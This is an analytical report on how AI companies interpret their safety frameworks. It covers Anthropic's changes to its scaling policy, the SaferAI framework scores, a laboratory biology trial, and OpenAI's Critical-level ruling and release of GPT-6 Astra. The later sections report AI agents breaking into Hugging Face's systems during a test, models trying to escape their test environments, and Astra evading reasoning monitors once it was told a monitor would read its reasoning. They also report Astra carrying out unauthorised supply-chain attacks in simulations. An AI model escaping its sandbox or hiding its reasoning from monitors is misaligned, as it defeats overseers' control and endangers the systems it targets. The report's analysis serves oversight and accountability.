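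Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and argued in the changelog that the danger from biological and similar weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The other ASL-3 threshold concerned models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. For that threshold, Anthropic was mainly worried that the models themselves might sabotage its work.

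The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it would also justify weaker protection against outsiders, because if theft matters little compared with jailbreaks, it matters little who the thief is. Anthropic distinguishes the employees from outsiders by saying there are few of them, but it didn't publish how many.

Greenblatt suspected that the number was high. If the definition covered everyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff. He pointed out that outside attackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its employees may not be highly protected against organised criminals, who were still in scope. Employees could also no longer test the company's security simply by asking themselves whether they could steal the weights.

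He also disagreed with Anthropic's reasons. He argued that as models become more valuable, people will want to steal them for purposes unrelated to weapons, and a stolen model could then spread widely. A thief could also use a model that does AI research to speed up a less careful project. ASL-3 security also has to be enough for every model below the next threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

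His most serious concern was that Anthropic might already have broken its policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security, or interim measures of equal strength, as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. He saw little reason for Anthropic to change the text in the last week if its security already met the old version. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late security review might have found a problem that Anthropic then contained until the policy changed.

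Karnofsky's later account makes the suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it. He considers protection against skilled employees with authorised access unattainable in the time available, so if the old text required it, Anthropic probably did not have it in early May. If the old text never required it, Anthropic was probably compliant all along and the amendment only clarified the wording. Under the policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and would try to clarify the text in the next update.

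Greenblatt did not think the change was very dangerous in itself, given what models could do in 2025. He praised Anthropic for keeping a public record of its amendments and said that other companies had made weaker security commitments. His main objection was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its compliance, which he thought would be unacceptable once the stakes were higher.

### Staff at the data centres

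A later dispute concerned the people who work at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers Anthropic partly relies on to run its models. Habryka argued that executives and staff at these companies could get to the machines that process Claude's weights, and that some of them could probably steal the weights with enough support from their superiors. All three companies also develop their own AI models, and corporate espionage teams are among the attackers that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop.

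Under the wording of version 2.2, such people seem to be sophisticated insiders, and therefore out of scope, because they have access to systems that process model weights. Karnofsky replied that he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, a data-centre worker without authorisation is an ordinary attacker, whom Anthropic must be highly protected against.

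Habryka took this as an admission of facts that put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Karnofsky disagreed. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against these people too, although he said the decision was not his and he did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' security.

The dispute then turned to how secure the data centres are. One participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that an independent security firm had found no gaps in the design. He argued that being able to enter a server room is very different from being able to read what is on the machines. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often found ways around such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand attackers with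 that kind of access.

Anthropic's report on ASL-3 offers some reassurance by listing the controls that partners must have, including approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. But the list does not show that these controls would stop a determined executive at a rival company. Nobody in the exchange had the evidence to settle that, and they could not agree on whom the standard covered. One of the people who advised Anthropic on the policy could not explain the wording, so other readers were unlikely to do better.

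### The missing definition of ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had an ASL-3 model but no public definition of ASL-4. (Obsolete is a newsletter about the AI industry.)

A spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the revision of October 2024. But according to Anthropic's changelog, the company dropped the promise only in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. Anthropic explained there that dangerous capabilities do not group neatly into levels, so the old rule would add needless complexity. The shorter summary on its website mentioned the new commitment to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade, but not the promise it replaced.

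After the article appeared, Anthropic told Obsolete that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is correct but incomplete. Version 2.1 had added one threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and another for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also assessed Opus 4 before release and concluded that it did not need ASL-4.

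The original promise also covered the tests for those capabilities, which Anthropic called "warning sign evaluations". Obsolete found no such detailed tests in the new policy. The policy didn't specify the safeguards either. For the weapons threshold, it said only that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections and would explain later what they were. The 2023 text said that "ASL" primarily means a set of safety measures, so a definition of ASL-4 without any measures leaves out the main part.

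The labels also caused confusion. One reply on Anthropic's behalf listed "AI R&D-4", the threshold for models that can replace a junior researcher, as an ASL-4 threshold. The policy requires ASL-3 security at that threshold, and the ASL-4 requirement begins one level higher.

The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic chose its tests before it saw the results. Without the definition, the company could decide what would count as an ASL-4 warning sign while it was already testing Opus 4. The missing definition did not make the model more dangerous if Anthropic was right that the model was well short of the next level.

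### Why the filters got built and the insider rule got rewritten

Of the five possible responses to a shortfall, Anthropic used every one except holding the model back.

| Promise | What Anthropic did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Resist misuse for weapons | Built filters, monitoring and rapid patching, then found the standard met | Strengthen the safeguards, then judge the requirement met |
| Protect the weights from outside thieves | Added more than 100 controls, then found the standard met | Strengthen the safeguards, then judge the requirement met |
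| Protect the weights from insiders with access | Excluded most of these insiders from the standard | Rewrite the requirement |
| Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the promise and published thresholds without the safeguards | Rewrite the requirement |
| Apply ASL-4 safeguards if a model needs them | Found that Opus 4 did not need them | Judge that the model never reached the threshold |

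The data-centre dispute belongs in the second row on Karnofsky's reading of the policy and in the third on the literal one.

Karnofsky attributes the difference to what was achievable. Researchers could build a good filter for a narrow set of topics in about a year, without using too much computing power or annoying too many customers. Protecting the weights from the people who work with them every day is much harder for a company that wants to keep its research fast. For example, a colleague might have to inspect every command a researcher runs, or the office might have to disconnect from the internet.

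The two promises also differed in how easily outsiders could catch a failure. Anyone with an account can attack the filters on a public model, and Anthropic pays people to do it, so somebody would probably have exposed poor filters within days. No outsider can try to steal the weights as an employee, so a weak insider rule would cause little embarrassment until a theft happened. This difference would have given Anthropic more reason to work on the filters even if both goals had been equally achievable. It is impossible to tell from one release whether ease of detection or achievability matters more.

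The deployment standard was also more lenient than the security standard, because it allowed some jailbreaks as long as Anthropic found and fixed them quickly. Imperfect filters could therefore meet it on the first day and improve afterwards. A theft of the weights can't be fixed this way, because Anthropic cannot patch a stolen copy.

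## How a company can find its existing measures sufficient

Anthropic could conclude that its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 met its deployment standard, despite a few potentially effective jailbreaks, because the standard set no threshold for passing. Other companies' frameworks also leave a lot to judgement. A company can often judge its safeguards adequate without changing them, and even close readers of its framework may be unable to show that it broke its commitments.

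In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI measured how much the frameworks leave open. Its researchers compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider", and published their reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying each other.

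These scores cover only the frameworks' text, so a company that publishes good promises scores well even if it ignores them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, which SaferAI scored, and Google DeepMind has amended its framework. The wording is still worth examining closely, because a company that wants to justify a decision will cite it.

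### Standards without a pass mark

No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but does not define "moderate". xAI refers to "appropriate information security standards" without describing them. OpenAI describes its security measures for High models in detail but does not specify how secure a model has to be.

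OpenAI got the highest score for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve. It wants them to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and restrict access to trusted users. Its engineers can use these goals to decide what to work on, but not to judge whether they have done enough.

Companies could derive a pass mark from the amount of risk they are willing to accept, but none states that amount as a combination of severity and probability. Under OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Even if its employees agreed that a model had a 1 in 50 chance of causing such harm within a year, they could not use the definition to decide whether to release it.

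### Safeguards to be chosen later

A company that postpones naming the safeguards it will require can wait until it has built some, then write a requirement that matches them exactly.

Google DeepMind lists deployment measures that it "may include" once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for High models without committing to any. G42 defines deployment measures for its first three capability levels but not for the fourth. Companies are more specific about security than about deployment, with best scores of 74% and 40% respectively. SaferAI suggests this is because security teams can borrow established methods, while people who defend AI models against misuse have few precedents.

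A firm promise to halt until the safeguards exist would limit the damage from postponing them, but no company scored above 50% for such a promise. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An executive who wanted to keep the system running could dispute either adjective, and even if both applied, xAI could do nothing without breaking its commitment, because "may" doesn't require it to act.

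When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, its two highest safety levels were still largely undefined. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Instead, it moved the demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry. This was more candid than setting an easy standard and announcing that it had met it, but it also meant Anthropic no longer had to build those safeguards alone.

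### Fewer attackers and fewer harms

A company can also meet a security standard by changing the standard to cover fewer attackers. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its standard to no longer require protection against most employees with access to its model weights.

A company can shorten its list of harms in the same way. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the 2026 policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations as a capability but had never made them a formal category. It did not explain the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophic harm.

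Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because, it argues, research on whether these dangers will materialise is still immature. That is a reason to be uncertain, but a company could respond to uncertainty by monitoring these risks instead of leaving them out. Google DeepMind includes the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions, but it calls its thresholds for this risk exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting it, so there is no test that a model could fail.

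Most companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk. Some limiting of the list makes sense, because nobody can prepare equally well for every danger, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out.

### The zone of ambiguity

A company does not need new safeguards if its model has not reached the threshold for them, and many thresholds are so vague that a company's claim to be below them is hard to dispute. Most frameworks use terms such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user) without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI is more precise about models that speed up AI research. One of its thresholds is an improvement the size of a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

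Anthropic's biology tests left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it cannot make a strong argument either that the risk is low or that it is high. A company's actions in this zone depend on which of the two it has to prove.

To keep its existing safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to prove that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic later explained that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. With the same evidence, a company that had to act only if danger was proven could have kept its old safeguards.

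Better evidence is hard to get. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that models soon approach the top score on the published question sets, and that it is unclear what these scores mean for real attacks. Anthropic has run trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well. These trials measure how good a plan is, but not whether the person could carry it out. Expert judgement can come from very few people. The group MCNAIR pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests behind one of Anthropic's 2026 findings that a model had not reached a weapons threshold.

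### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public study of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory did not settle the question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved harmless versions of the materials a dangerous project would use.

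The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and, without safety filters, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had no instructor or written procedure and had to work out which materials they needed. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

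The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

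Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Their planning formula implies that a much larger trial would be needed, with about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, and about 2,500 per group to detect an increase of a third.

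Some of the other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards to make up for the low number of successes.

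A company that preferred to leave its safeguards alone could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference, while a more cautious company could just as truthfully report that AI probably helped and might have more than doubled the success rate. A bigger trial would narrow the range of plausible effects, but the company would still have to decide whether an increase from, say, 7% to 9% is "meaningful", and it could do so before it sees the result.

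The trial also does not measure the worst case. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on separate, simplified tasks, so success did not mean that someone could carry out a whole project. But more practised users or better tools might have got more out of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models during the trial, and the participants received them partway through. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles.

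This is probably the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic said it had supported. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes an earlier post in which Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum was one of the trial's three funders, and Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operation, but they do not name Anthropic itself as a funder. Karnofsky also described the results of Anthropic's trial as "forthcoming" six days after the paper's date, though he may have written that earlier. According to the paper, the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

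### Comparisons with competitors

A company can argue that its safeguards are good enough because a competitor's are worse. Safety frameworks have allowed for this argument from the start, because a cautious company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer.

In 2023, METR proposed an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

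Williams and Freund traced how Anthropic's clause changed. The first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, published in October 2024, let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious or reckless. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed. It still promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government.

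OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, but it requires OpenAI to conclude that it is adding no meaningful danger, whereas METR had wanted a company to admit that it was doing something dangerous.

Other companies build the comparison into the threshold. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Google DeepMind compares its models with those that are "widely available". As competitors' models improve, a company with such a threshold may find that its own model no longer counts as dangerous, and it does not have to announce that it is using an exception.

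The argument about added risk can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose four companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. Attackers will use the fifth model, so any one of the other four can drop to blocking 30% without adding much danger. If all four do so, and a regulator then makes the fifth company block 90%, attackers still have four poorly protected models.

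The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. And if a dangerous model is already free to download, expensive filters on another model may prevent very little harm. But a company that wants an exception on these grounds usually decides for itself whether the exception is justified, with limited knowledge of its competitors' safeguards. Williams and Freund warn that relying on an escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false.

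Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead starts with a weaker set of promised safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

### The executives who decide

People who want to release a model will find it easier to make all these judgements in its favour. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and lets leaders act without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train and release models and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. SaferAI could not tell whether the officer was meant to make these decisions or challenge the people who made them. Companies in other high-risk industries often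 separate these jobs to reduce the influence of commercial pressure on safety decisions.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to push back against management. But OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders, and Naver, a South Korean technology company, gives the final decision to its board or a risk committee. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework provided for an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards worked.

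An outside reviewer can find a company's safety argument inadequate even when the company has accepted it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and its executives accepted the argument for this conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion, though this does not show that the risk was high.

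### What Karnofsky's account can prove

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it had declared that a model had reached the next thresholds, which he thought would bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare the capabilities absent or the safeguards on track, but did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

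He was well placed to notice this pressure because he advised on the policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and his account does not flatter his employer. However, he also led the work on the new policy and was explaining why the old one needed replacing, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's drawbacks. Williams and Freund repeat the point about incentives, but they are reporting Anthropic's justification and do not independently confirm it.

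His account is good evidence that the pressure existed at one company, but not that it changed any decision, since he names none. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of whether pressure has affected their own thinking. Readers would need the test results and the internal arguments to check it. Anthropic decided against the pressure when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without proof that the model needed it. But by then it had spent months building those safeguards and could release the model with them. If the decision had been about the next level, Anthropic would probably have had to stop.

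Anthropic's solution was to stop requiring an automatic pause when a Risk Report has an alarming conclusion. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier for the company to write honest reports. He may be right, but the change also lets the company carry on after admitting to a high risk.

### The case for discretion

The main argument for leaving decisions to judgement is that people who write rules in advance often guess wrong. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. A company that had tied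 its threshold to that test would have declared an emergency, even though the trial later gave little reason to think that novices had become much more dangerous.

Rigid rules can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky argues that when employees find a required measure unreasonable, they try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. He would rather get as much risk reduction as possible for a given commercial burden, because very burdensome measures that achieve little could turn people against safety work in general. He also says that a binding commitment helps prevent mistakes if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation correctly, but makes it harder to do the right thing if they did not.

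This argument assumes that the people with discretion want to reduce risk. Karnofsky accepts that a company with the flexibility to do the right thing also has the flexibility to do nothing, and he expects the policies to work mainly where some employees take them seriously. Readers of a company's framework cannot tell whether the company has such employees or whether those employees win their arguments.

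Hong and colleagues also used discretion. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of DNA to work with. The new figure matched what their own staff could produce. They reported the change, and they made it before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the figure to favour one result. By contrast, executives who reinterpret a safety requirement after a failed test already know which reading will let them release the model.

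## Decisions at thresholds from July 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's executives repeatedly had to make such judgements between July 2025 and late 2026, as the company's models reached the High level in biology and then both levels in cybersecurity. OpenAI usually added safeguards, sometimes at considerable cost, and it cancelled the release of one finished model. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough for each model it released, and it rarely published the score they had to reach.

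### Biology, from ChatGPT agent to Astra

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misuse before a High model's release and security controls during its development. OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, as it had no proof that the product could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic had applied much the same reasoning to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

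Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal ruling. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined in June 2025 how it would strengthen its safeguards, expand testing and add security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Starting early probably made the ruling easier, because declaring that a model had reached the threshold no longer meant a long delay.

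More than a year later, OpenAI applied the same level to GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable widely available model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether a model can solve problems that arise in a laboratory. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. OpenAI based the thresholds on how well experts did.

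| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded the one for hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This is cautious, since a model that refuses a question may know the answer. A company looking for a reason to lower the level could have used the raw scores, which exceeded only two of the four thresholds. OpenAI kept Astra at High, but said laboratory studies with novices might eventually change that conclusion. The trial with 153 novices shows how long such a study could leave the question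 open.

Most of the biology safeguards already existed, including filters, account bans and special access for vetted researchers. OpenAI improved Astra's own refusals. On OpenAI's test of the most dangerous biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. So about one in six of the requests it should have refused got a substantive answer, although such answers can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. OpenAI did not publish a passing score for this test, so outsiders can tell that the safeguards improved but not whether they passed.

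OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, which would have required safeguards during development. It used four tests, three of them new, of whether a model can predict how proteins and viruses behave. Astra came closest to the threshold on a task about a virus that scientists use to deliver genes, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the same task. Astra missed the other three thresholds by wide margins.

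OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary and acknowledged that they were difficult to set. It had consulted 14 outside experts about the new ones. OpenAI changed its tests shortly before the ruling, which a company that wanted a reassuring result might also do, but the change did not affect the outcome. OpenAI reported Astra's scores on the two tests it was retiring, and they were even further below the old thresholds: 0% against 30% on one, and 11.3% against 90% on the other.

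### Pausing work on Astra

The decision on cybersecurity was harder. The framework classifies a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. In 2025, it had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level.

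On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. The new rules included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

Whether this partial pause satisfied the framework depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it had listed the controls and stopped any work that lacked them, and that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, only failed to rule that out. A stricter reader could answer that all development should have stopped, because a list of controls is not a standard unless it states how well they must work. The framework supports both readings, but even the lenient one required OpenAI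 to interrupt valuable work before it was sure of the danger.

OpenAI had already slowed its training for another reason. During a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, it reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra-related jobs while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

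Under the extra monitoring, detectors checked every token (a word or part of a word) that the models produced and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

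These measures are the strongest evidence so far that a company will slow down its own research for safety. But the written plan explains only part of what OpenAI did. The two-week pause followed the break-in, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Critical threshold did have an effect of its own. After 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring from Astra's training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to that work.

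OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, saying that the new requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Four days after restarting the run, OpenAI ruled that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

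OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

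Some of the evidence would have supported a classification below Critical. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts had described two successes against hardened systems, and the company could have argued that this fell short of the "many" in its framework.

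OpenAI did not take that option, but the stricter ruling was less burdensome than it might look. The company had already announced that Astra might be Critical, so a finding that it wasn't would have attracted scrutiny. It had also spent weeks on the additional safeguards and believed that it could release the model with them, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have ruled if a Critical finding had meant a year's delay.

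### A standard and a passing result on the same day

*Path to Astra* requires Astra to have safeguards before release that "robustly prevent" people from using the model to attack important systems and can "rapidly detect and contain" attacks the model starts on its own initiative.

OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Its posts of 7 and 18 August had listed many controls but not these two outcomes. OpenAI's staff may have agreed on the outcomes earlier, but outsiders first read them alongside the result, so they could not hold the company to them. OpenAI also gave no numbers for "robustly" or "rapidly". This is a weaker form of pre-commitment than the framework seemed to offer in 2025.

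OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were substantial. The company trained the model to resist jailbreaks, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were written to defeat earlier models, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol look worse, but half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can stop the model if it seems to be exceeding its instructions.

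OpenAI withheld much of Astra's cyber ability from ordinary users. Asked to write a sample attack showing that a flaw can be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with the standard safeguards and 92% for vetted defenders with a level of access called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release was also gradual: a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days.

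In testing before the release, OpenAI's automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got help with writing attacks, and the company added defences against them. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that both got around OpenAI's rules and left the model able to do the forbidden work well. OpenAI gave these firms more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, so their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by uninformed outsiders would be.

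The new monitor runs alongside the model, so it may detect a harmful action only after it has happened. OpenAI does not apply it to one older developer interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests lack the identifiers the system needs to link them and pause the conversation automatically.

After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report because some details would help attackers. The summary omits the scores that the defences against misuse had to reach.

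### Was Astra too hard to monitor?

The main public objection to the release concerned the monitor. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that this text had become less useful to monitors just as the model reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber danger.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found some support for this worry. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same success rate only on problems that take people under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of cases, up from 48%. A model with these two abilities could do more of its planning where a monitor can't see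 it.

OpenAI found signs of this itself. It told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. The monitor, which had access only to the reasoning, caught far fewer attacks than when OpenAI didn't mention the monitor. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A second monitor, which also had access to Astra's actions, caught every attack.

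OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Most of the evasion occurred when testers instructed the model to evade, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. The monitor that OpenAI deployed also has access to the model's actions, not just its reasoning. These are decent arguments, but they make the case for going ahead depend heavily on the claim that Astra rarely tries to do anything it would need to hide.

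That claim rested largely on OpenAI's own tests. On the hardest tasks in one cyber evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September it updated the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

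Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported a less favourable result from an outside test. In simulations, the UK institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain. Such an attack reaches its victims by tampering with software that they trust. OpenAI's finding could still be right, since a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another, but the result weakens the case for relying on Astra's good behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring.

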